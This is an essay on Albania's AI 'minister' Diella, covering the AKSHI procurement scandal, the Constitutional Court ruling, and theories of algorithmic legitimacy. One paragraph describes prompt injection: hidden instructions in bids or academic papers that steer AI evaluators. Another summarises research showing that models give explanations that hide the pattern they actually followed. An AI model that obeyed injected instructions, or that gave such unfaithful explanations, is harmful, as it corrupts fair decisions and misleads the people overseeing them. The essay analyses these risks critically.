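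This work may well have reduced petty corruption. Albanians used to bribe officials for a quick document or an appointment, and Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție* credits online applications with ending the practice. The credit belongs mostly to the website, since people can fill in a form at home without a clerk or an avatar. The website has also created new middlemen. About 95 per cent of state services are now available only online, and some people who can't use a computer pay private shops to apply for them. 24 Orë's *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* describes a pensioner who paid about $12 for a printed family certificate that the state provides free.

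Diella was meant to do a much harder job in procurement, gathering the bids for public contracts and assessing which bidder was best qualified. A year after the appointment, Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been finished. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, which relays her comments, adds that Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget of its own.

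In November 2026 Rama announced that work was starting on a new procurement system. Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare paperwork, while Diella will keep a file on every business so that firms need not collect the same documents for each bid. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella. The planned tasks are useful but clerical, and fall well short of judging who should win a contract. Until the system assesses real bids, nobody can compare its choices with those of the officials it was supposed to improve on.

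### The agency behind the minister

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime, known as SPAK, announced an investigation into tenders at AKSHI, the agency that runs Diella. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were put under house arrest. Tirana Times reports that the measures covered eight people in all.

Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some paid in cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. They also suspended a deputy police chief in Tirana on suspicion of protecting the group.

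The most serious allegation concerns Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur whose company had challenged more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He says that in August 2025 men in a car with a police siren seized him, put a hood over his head, threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints, and let him go when he agreed. Prosecutors suspect that the group that profited from the tenders also arranged the kidnapping.

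None of this has been proved. IntelliNews reported that by mid-August 2026 prosecutors had indicted nobody and the investigation was still open. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País reported in September that there was no sign that anyone had used the platform for the alleged offences. A widely repeated story that the AI minister had been caught stealing is false. It came from a Croatian satirical website, and the chairman of Russia's lower house repeated it at a meeting attended by Vladimir Putin, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026).

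The case is still awkward for Rama's argument, because the people who write the program, choose its data and hold its passwords have relatives they could favour, even though the program does not. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on Balkan law at King's College London, asked whether Diella's creators could have set it up to let dubious contracts through or to give the government unreliable data. No one has shown that they did. But outsiders need to be able to check, and for now the agency in charge of the system reports directly to the prime minister, as Anliker, a journalist at the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, points out. Many of the largest contracts that a reliable system would have to examine come from the prime minister's own government.

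### Who answers for it

When Rama presented Diella, the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party went to the Constitutional Court to challenge two presidential decrees of September 2025 that made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given Rama duties found nowhere in the constitution or the law. The court dismissed the case by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

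Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the Democratic Party's request concerning the "virtual minister" Diella without deciding whether a government may have an AI minister. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the court considers three ways it might have had the power to hear the case.

- The court can review acts that lay down general rules, but the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister.
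- It can settle disputes between institutions over their powers, but the members of parliament were not a party to any such dispute.
- It can check whether an official is eligible for office, but it found no official to check.

With the last point, the court nearly conceded the opposition's case. The members of parliament had argued that Diella did not meet the requirements for a minister. The court found that it was a software platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act on its own, and that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet, so the rules on who may be a minister did not apply. In law, Albania has no AI minister, and the prime minister is responsible for the program that holds the title.

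Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to rule on the merits, and argued that a minister must be a human who carries political and legal responsibility for decisions. They said that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the government is organised, so it could not be dismissed as a matter of image (24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026)).

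The majority said that responsibility for what such a system does always stays with the body or official to whom the law gave the power, and that technology is no excuse for avoiding it. The court also wants a clear legal basis for any public use of AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if somebody may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). One judge who agreed with the dismissal thought the majority had analysed more than the case required.

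This is a better answer than holding the programmer responsible, because a firm that loses a contract unfairly can pursue the office that awarded it. But an official can be legally responsible for a ranking without understanding how the system produced it, and then the tracing condition still fails. The official might also find it safer to approve whatever ranking the system produces. Bail judges in Kentucky seem to have found similar protection from blame in official recommendations.

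### What fixed scoring can remove

The case for automated procurement doesn't depend on Rama or AKSHI, and part of it is strong. If officials publish a scoring formula before the bids arrive and a computer applies it, an evaluator can no longer take a bribe to mark one bid up, and losing firms can recalculate the scores themselves. Software can also keep bids encrypted until the deadline so that nobody can leak a rival's price, an advantage that CIN's *Digitalisation for Transparent Public Procurement* claims for such systems. If the state already holds each firm's documents, an official has less opportunity to disqualify a good bid over a missing certificate.

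The formula itself is harder to protect. In a hypothetical tender with two bidders, the lower bid gets all the points for price, and the higher bid gets a fraction of them equal to the lower price divided by the higher. The firm that has completed more similar contracts gets all the points for experience, and the other gets a proportional share.

| | Price | Similar past contracts | Score with 70 points for price, 30 for experience | Score with 60 for price, 40 for experience |
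|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €1.0 million | 5 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Firm B | €1.3 million | 10 | 83.8 | 86.2 |

Moving ten points from price to experience changes the winner and costs the public €300,000. Either split looks reasonable, so an auditor who read the tender could not tell whether the official had chosen it honestly or been bribed. An official who wanted to be surer of the result could exclude firm A before scoring began by requiring eight past contracts, and the computer would apply that rule impartially.

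Other kinds of corruption happen before there are any bids to score. The Albanian Mechanism's blog post *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* alleges that the people behind the AKSHI scheme inflated the value of tenders in advance, and attributes to one of them a remark about turning a project worth 2 million into one worth 4. A formula that ranks bids would pick the best of the inflated ones. Comparing prices with past contracts would help only if those contracts were honestly priced, since a doubled price would look normal if the agency had been paying double for years.

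In a separate case, prosecutors accuse Belinda Balluku, Rama's former deputy, of violating equality in public tenders, including several for a ring road around Tirana. Vox News' *Almost zero competition in the 450 million Euro Grand Ring Road project* (2025) cites a court decision describing phone messages, sent five days before bids were due, about who should get the work. That allegation is unproven too, and Rama has criticised her suspension from office. But if firms and officials agree on a winner beforehand, the other bids are not real competition, and a scoring program will confirm the agreed result.

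Automated scoring also cannot protect competitors from violence, and it would have left Meçe just as exposed to the alleged kidnapping. His complaints were a way of correcting bad awards, and the alleged kidnapping was an attack on that.

Diella is built on a language model, which, unlike a published formula, may not give the same answer every time it reads the same bids. The text of a bid could also influence it in ways that no one intended. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found academic papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A bidder could hide similar instructions in a bid without bribing anyone.

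AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that studies automated decisions, warned that Diella "opens the gates to corruption on a new scale". The worry is reasonable because a corrupt evaluator can sell only the tenders he handles, whereas somebody who controls a national system could influence all of them. But one system is easier to inspect than hundreds of evaluators, provided the government lets outsiders inspect it.

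### Evidence from electronic tenders

Electronic procurement is much older than Diella, and economists have measured some of its effects. Sean Lewis-Faupel, Yusuf Neggers, Benjamin Olken and Rohini Pande studied public works in India and Indonesia in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2016). Regions in both countries moved their tenders online at different times, so the researchers could compare regions that had switched with those that had not yet.

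The study of online tendering in India and Indonesia found no evidence that governments paid less, but road quality improved in India and projects in Indonesia had fewer delays. Winning firms were more likely to come from outside the region, which suggests that the main benefit came from letting better contractors compete. Firms that can find tenders online don't need a contact in the office to hear about them. People still judged the bids, so the study supports open tenders more than it supports letting a machine pick the winner.

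It also gives little reason to expect tenders free of corruption. Albania has required electronic bidding for most public contracts since 2009, so if the allegations about AKSHI are true, the rigging took place under an electronic system.

Neighbouring Kosovo has a more modest system, in which all bids are electronic. The procurement regulator estimates that this saves firms about €100 per bid, or some €2 million a year across more than 20,000 bids. The system also publishes procurement plans, tender documents, signed contracts and the names of bidders in a form that anyone can download, according to the Open Contracting Partnership (2021), which promotes openness in public contracts. A local campaign group runs a separate website that makes the data easier to follow.

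With data like these, a journalist or a losing bidder can write a program that looks for warning signs, such as tenders with a single bidder, very short deadlines or requirements that only one firm could meet. Because the program cannot award contracts, people have less to gain from corrupting it, and a mistake only wastes some of an investigator's time. Albania's plan to use AI for risk analysis could work the same way, but it would be more convincing if people who do not report to the prime minister could also run the analysis.

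## Whether better judgement gives a right to decide

Suppose Albania eventually gets what Edi Rama promised, a system that chooses contractors better than any official and that nobody can bribe or tamper with. Its record would be a good reason to consult it, but might not give it the right to award the contracts.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts the question of whether a system should have power over people before the question of how fairly it treats them, because anyone who asks the second has already assumed that it should. Amsterdam's data scientists worked hard to make their welfare model treat groups equally, but the Participation Council objected to having the model at all.

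### Crawford's argument

Matthew Crawford's 2019 essay in American Affairs takes the court judgment as its model of a proper decision. A judge who rules against someone writes an opinion that ties the ruling to law, precedent and common sense. The loser can dispute each step of that opinion, whereas a ruling without one would be a mere order.

1. Officials have authority, as opposed to mere power, only if they can give reasons that the people they govern can question and dispute.
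2. A trained model's output depends on so many learned connections that even its programmers usually cannot explain it.
3. An official who relies on such a model therefore has no reasons of this kind to give.
4. So rule by trained models is power without authority.

Crawford considers whether people might trust a competent but inscrutable government. He grants that seventeenth-century Europeans accepted absolute monarchs as legitimate for a while. But he thinks such trust would mean abandoning liberalism's founding insight, that power corrupts.

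The law professor Philip Hamburger wrote that rulers are always tempted to "exert more power with less effort". Crawford thinks officials like algorithms for this reason, and he takes the effort to be that of persuading people. A manager who buys an algorithm from an outside firm doesn't have to persuade anybody or take responsibility for the result. This part of his argument applies even to algorithms that are easy to explain. Anyone could have explained Robodebt's division by 26, but officials escaped public pressure by leaving it out of the Cabinet proposal.

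Much of the essay is an attack on progressive politics. Crawford claims that managers use algorithms to enforce fast-changing social norms, and that Google and Barack Obama both believed that voters who disagreed with them merely lacked good information. The four steps above don't depend on these claims, and a conservative government that used an inscrutable model to decide whom to deport would fail the same test.

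### Reasons that come afterwards

Crawford concedes that people are bad at observing their own thinking, and often make up a respectable reason afterwards. In a well-known study reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice.

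Language models have a similar weakness. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and produced plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Crawford wrote his essay before chatbots of this kind, so his second step needs amending. A model can now supply any number of reasons, but they may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

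Defenders of algorithms object that Crawford compares the machine with an ideal official. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that algorithms should be compared with actual human decision-making, including its biases and inconsistency. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, stresses inconsistency in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022). *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88 per cent. Both judges could presumably give reasons for each decision, yet an applicant's chances depended heavily on which one heard the case.

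Crawford has no good answer to the asylum figures. His concession about rationalising weakens his argument less, because a judge's opinion is useful even if it is a poor record of her thinking. An appeal court checks whether the stated reasons support the result, and can overturn the ruling if they don't. The opinion also commits the judge to her stated reasons. If she refuses one applicant because a document is missing, the next applicant without it can point out that she once accepted somebody who didn't have it. A model's written explanation might also satisfy an appeal court, but it commits nobody unless an official adopts it as the agency's own.

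### "What makes you boss?"

Unlike Crawford's objection, David Estlund's would apply even to a machine that could explain itself perfectly. Estlund, an American philosopher, thinks that knowing better does not by itself confer authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, and imagines the reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor who is right that a patient needs an operation must still get the patient's consent.

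Estlund argues that because a state forces its decisions on everyone, the case for its authority must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Rule by the knowledgeable, or epistocracy, fails this test because reasonable people can doubt any proposed list of the knowledgeable. Educated voters, for example, might share biases of race or class that outweigh the benefits of their education. According to Crooked Timber's *Democratic legitimacy and democracy's priority* (2013), Estlund seems to concede that epistocracy could be justified after a correction for such demographic differences. But Estlund also worries about biases that nobody has identified and so nobody could correct. Amsterdam had a milder version of this problem when its correction for nationality widened the gap for parents.

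In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's worry from experts to machines. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He points out that people who judge a government only by its results should want to give power to whatever gets the best results, which could be a computer. His argument against giving a computer that power has two premises.

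1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so different products sit side by side. The workers understand that this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything without the software. He thinks citizens need to understand more than a program's purpose. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, for example, they must be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every detail of the calculation. Trade secrets, rules that a model has learned, and layers of old code written by different teams make those factors harder to examine.

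Danaher does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms. He thinks legitimacy also depends on results, such as the public services funded by catching tax evaders. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated profiling could protect minorities, and that a privileged majority may prefer human officials because it can count on their bias. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into the code, but he thinks careful design could make some decisions fairer. He still ends up doubting that people can either resist algocracy or adapt to it without losing something valuable.

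### Two attempts to weaken the argument

Chomanski (2022) thinks Danaher's first premise is more plausible in a weaker form. If people cannot understand a decision, that is a reason to doubt its legitimacy, but a government may have stronger reasons in the decision's favour. Legitimacy then comes in degrees. To show why a government might have such reasons, he imagines a queen trying a criminal case. An ideal queen weighs the evidence and accurately reports why she convicted, but a more realistic queen is swayed by things unrelated to the evidence, so her subjects do not get the transparent reasoning that critics demand of algorithms.

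Chomanski also makes the demand for understanding stricter. He compares publishing computer code that people can't read to opening a public consultation to everyone but holding it somewhere reachable only by helicopter. Learning to read code takes time and money, and those most likely to face a welfare or bail algorithm have the least of both. Most other voters have no incentive to learn on their behalf.

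Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to them. Hardly any airline passengers could explain how TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, calculates a climb, but this doesn't wrong them. People with a Robodebt, however, had a right to dispute the debt, and a letter that hid the income averaging behind it made that right nearly useless.

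Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these duties in the relevant sense, so critics need another basis for calling their rule illegitimate. This step is less convincing as a guide to present-day government, because a public agency that uses a program keeps its duties, as Albania's Constitutional Court said about Diella. The argument might matter if a program governed alone.

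### Justifying the rule instead of the result

A rule can be justified in public even when a particular result cannot be explained. For example, when too many families apply to a popular school, the authorities sometimes draw lots. Nobody can tell a disappointed parent why the child next door got the place, but the authorities can explain that the lottery gave every child the same chance.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes a similar case for AI. If explaining each output is impractical, an agency can publish stable principles about what its system is for and what it will not do. It can also send people short, plain-language letters when a decision has serious consequences, and offer them a review that gives a proper answer. Lazar (2024) likewise thinks, in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, that algorithmic power can be acceptable if its aims are justified, its procedures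 are legitimate and the people using it have the authority to do so. The American kidney rule came fairly close to this standard, though its formula is simple enough to explain individual rankings as well.

A trained model accepts or rejects applicants because of facts about them, whereas a child who loses a school lottery doesn't lose because of anything about her. A rejected applicant can reasonably want to know which facts were used and whether they should count, and he can't learn either from a general statement that the model reduces fraud.

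One popular solution is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have altered the result. A bank might tell a customer that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £2,000 more. This helps her apply again, but not argue that the bank gives income too much weight. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that counterfactuals and transparency both promise to empower people but leave them problematically dependent. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise how the state uses its power.

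### What people accept

Abiri uses "legitimacy" as sociologists do, to mean that people believe a power is rightful. Experiments can measure that belief, but people can be wrong about whether a government has a right to rule.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested how two kinds of openness affect trust in automated decisions. He gave people descriptions of decisions, one refusing a visa and the other raising a suspicion of welfare fraud, and varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the decision came with an explanation. Explanations raised trust more than access did, which supports Chomanski's doubts about publishing code. But the effects were not consistent across the two decisions, so an agency should not assume that a good explanation will gain people's trust. The study also did not test whether explanations helped anyone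 spot a mistake, and a convincing explanation of a wrong decision could be harmful.

In a 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 572 people judged three ways of making European Union policy: by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. They tended to regard decisions by the AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians alone, but thought that politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. People therefore seem fairly comfortable with AI advice on policy as long as someone they can vote out makes the decision. The arrangements were hypothetical, though, and people who have lost a benefit might feel differently.

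### A hundred and one voters

Some defenders of democracy also claim that the public judges better than experts do. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a probability *p* of choosing correctly. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

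*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.55, this comes to 0.166 + 0.408 = 0.57, slightly better than one voter. For any odd number *n*, the probability is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

| Number of voters | Each right 55% of the time, independently | Each right 45% of the time, independently | Each right 55% of the time, with a shared source |
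|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 74% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 75% |

Large numbers magnify a small disadvantage as much as a small advantage. The last column shows the effect of shared errors. All the voters read the same news report, which misleads them on a quarter of questions. They have a 40 per cent chance of being right on those questions and a 60 per cent chance on the others, which averages 55 per cent. But the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong whenever the report is misleading, so adding voters can't raise its accuracy above 75 per cent. A program that every office uses is an extreme case, because a thousand copies make the same errors and are no more accurate than a single voter.

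Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that people judge independently, but people who discuss a question no longer do. Discussion therefore makes a group more accurate only if it improves each person's judgement enough to outweigh the errors they pick up from one another.

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a democracy should include everyone because nobody knows in advance whose perspective the next problem will require. She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which problem-solvers use different rules of thumb to search for the best solution. Groups picked at random could outperform groups of the best individuals, because the best individuals tended to search in the same way and get stuck in the same places. The model depends on strong assumptions, including that everyone recognises a better solution when somebody finds it, which is plausible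 for a faulty bridge but much less so for immigration policy.

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that most voters know very little about politics and that many of their errors are systematic, so they do not cancel out. This would put voters in the third column of the table on some questions. Brennan claims that incompetence takes away the right to rule, not that knowledge confers it, so Estlund's reply doesn't apply to his argument. If a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence, the state should not enforce the verdict, and Brennan thinks the same of an election that voters decide in ignorance.

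One remedy Brennan proposes, in *Debating Democracy* (2021, with Landemore), would itself mechanise decision-making. Everyone would vote, take a short quiz on basic political facts and record details such as age and income. A statistical model would then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and that estimate would decide the election. If 52 per cent voted against a trade treaty but the model put informed support at 55 per cent, the treaty would pass. The result would depend less on voters' mistakes, but heavily on any made by the people who wrote the quiz and built the model. If high and low scorers also differed in ways that weren't recorded, the estimate could wrongly treat the effects of those differences as effects of knowledge, which is the same worry Estlund raises about hidden biases.

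### Discussion has designers too

Both sides can cite experiments on deliberation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups discuss subjects such as climate change in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado. Discussion made the Boulder groups more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and reduced the differences of opinion within each group. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. They mixed Republicans with Democrats, and provided moderators, balanced briefing papers and experts to question. The two parties' supporters moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals.

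Who was in the groups and how they were run probably explain much of the difference. If so, deliberation also shifts the source of error, in this case to the organisers, who decide who attends, what the briefing papers contain and which experts appear. A mistake in the briefing affects every group, much as a bad threshold affects every claimant. Unlike most claimants, participants can challenge the briefing while there is still time to change their minds.

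Neither experiment could establish whether the participants ended up closer to the truth. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) state as a general principle, without testing it, that deliberation produces new solutions as well as combining what people already know. They also point out that no science can determine which goal a government should optimise. This exposes a limit of Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that a correct answer exists and so does not apply to questions without one, such as the dispute over who should get a donated kidney.

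White and Neblo (2021), in *Capturing the Public*, similarly distinguish technical rationality, which covers efficient means to a given end, from practical reason, which also covers whether the end is worth pursuing. They believe that deliberation is the only stable source of legitimacy for choices about ends, and that American agencies have too little of it. They argue that creating an agency can make matters worse, because each side then knows that the other could capture it by winning an election, and both have a reason to prepare for a fight instead of talking in good faith.

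Yet the polls they cite hardly suggest that Americans prefer elected bodies to expert ones. The Internal Revenue Service, which collects taxes, had an approval rating of 65 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for Congress. White and Neblo conclude that there is no general crisis of trust in expert administration, only a series of conflicts over particular agencies. The figures also show that Congress is far from being a legislature that persuades the public by exchanging reasons, so giving it more decisions would not automatically make those decisions more deliberative.

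### Decisions to keep for people

Two papers from 2026 take opposite approaches to AI in government. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, by Engin, Gordon and colleagues, proposes reserving for people a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person would have to take part in making these decisions, and reviewing the output afterwards would not be enough.

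They accept that a good algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect, a point they take from Coglianese and David Lehr, and they do not claim that people would decide better. They reply that these advantages improve the decision but leave nobody to answer for it, since nobody can punish or remove a program. They also warn that better machines will make this problem worse, because the more often a system is right, the less reason an official has to disagree with it.

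This argument has a gap, because a person can evidently answer for a decision without taking part in it. In the paper's own example of traditional accountability, a minister answers to parliament for every decision made under her authority, though she is absent from most of them. Engin and colleagues could reply that some clerk was present, and that a minister who approves a program cannot foresee all the cases it will handle. That is a fair reason to want a human involved in unusual cases, but a weaker one for routine cases, and their category is broad enough to include many of these. A speeding fine, for example, is coercive, but few drivers would gain much from having an official present when a camera records the offence.

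Keeping humans in charge can also harm the people they judge. If most bail judges make worse decisions when they override an algorithm, some defendants will be jailed because a human made the decision. Engin and colleagues may still be right that the state owes a defendant a person who takes responsibility for jailing him. But that person should have to show that overriding the algorithm does more good than harm.

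Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could make agencies more accountable. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but the experts' work is then too complicated for courts, legislators and the public to check, a problem he calls the capability-accountability trap. Courts have responded by requiring agencies to follow procedures and keep records, which has slowed agencies down without making their work easy to understand. For example, changing one number in the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

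Caputo hopes that AI will let outsiders question such a record easily, by translating technical passages and finding the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. He also proposes three legal changes to control the agencies' own use of AI.

- Agencies would keep a file on each system, covering its purpose, its tests and its successive versions.
- A software update that in effect changed a rule would have to go through the procedure for changing a rule.
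- Courts would defer to an agency if it had audited its system properly, instead of deferring to its expertise.

The rule about updates addresses a danger that has already occurred elsewhere. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after an update to a different part of the software, and an update to a benefits system could similarly change who gets paid. An audit is less helpful to someone whose case is unusual. The claimant with two part-time jobs, for example, would still need a way to challenge her result.

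Caputo admits that AI may not develop as his plan requires, and that agencies and courts may not use it well. Engin and colleagues would add that having one AI system review another only adds a step unless a person at the end understands the decision and answers for it. In Caputo's plan, that person would often be a judge. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the Supreme Court's deliberations on a technical air pollution dispute, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." An AI summary might help a judge understand the dispute well enough to disagree with the agency, but the judge might also defer to the summary instead.
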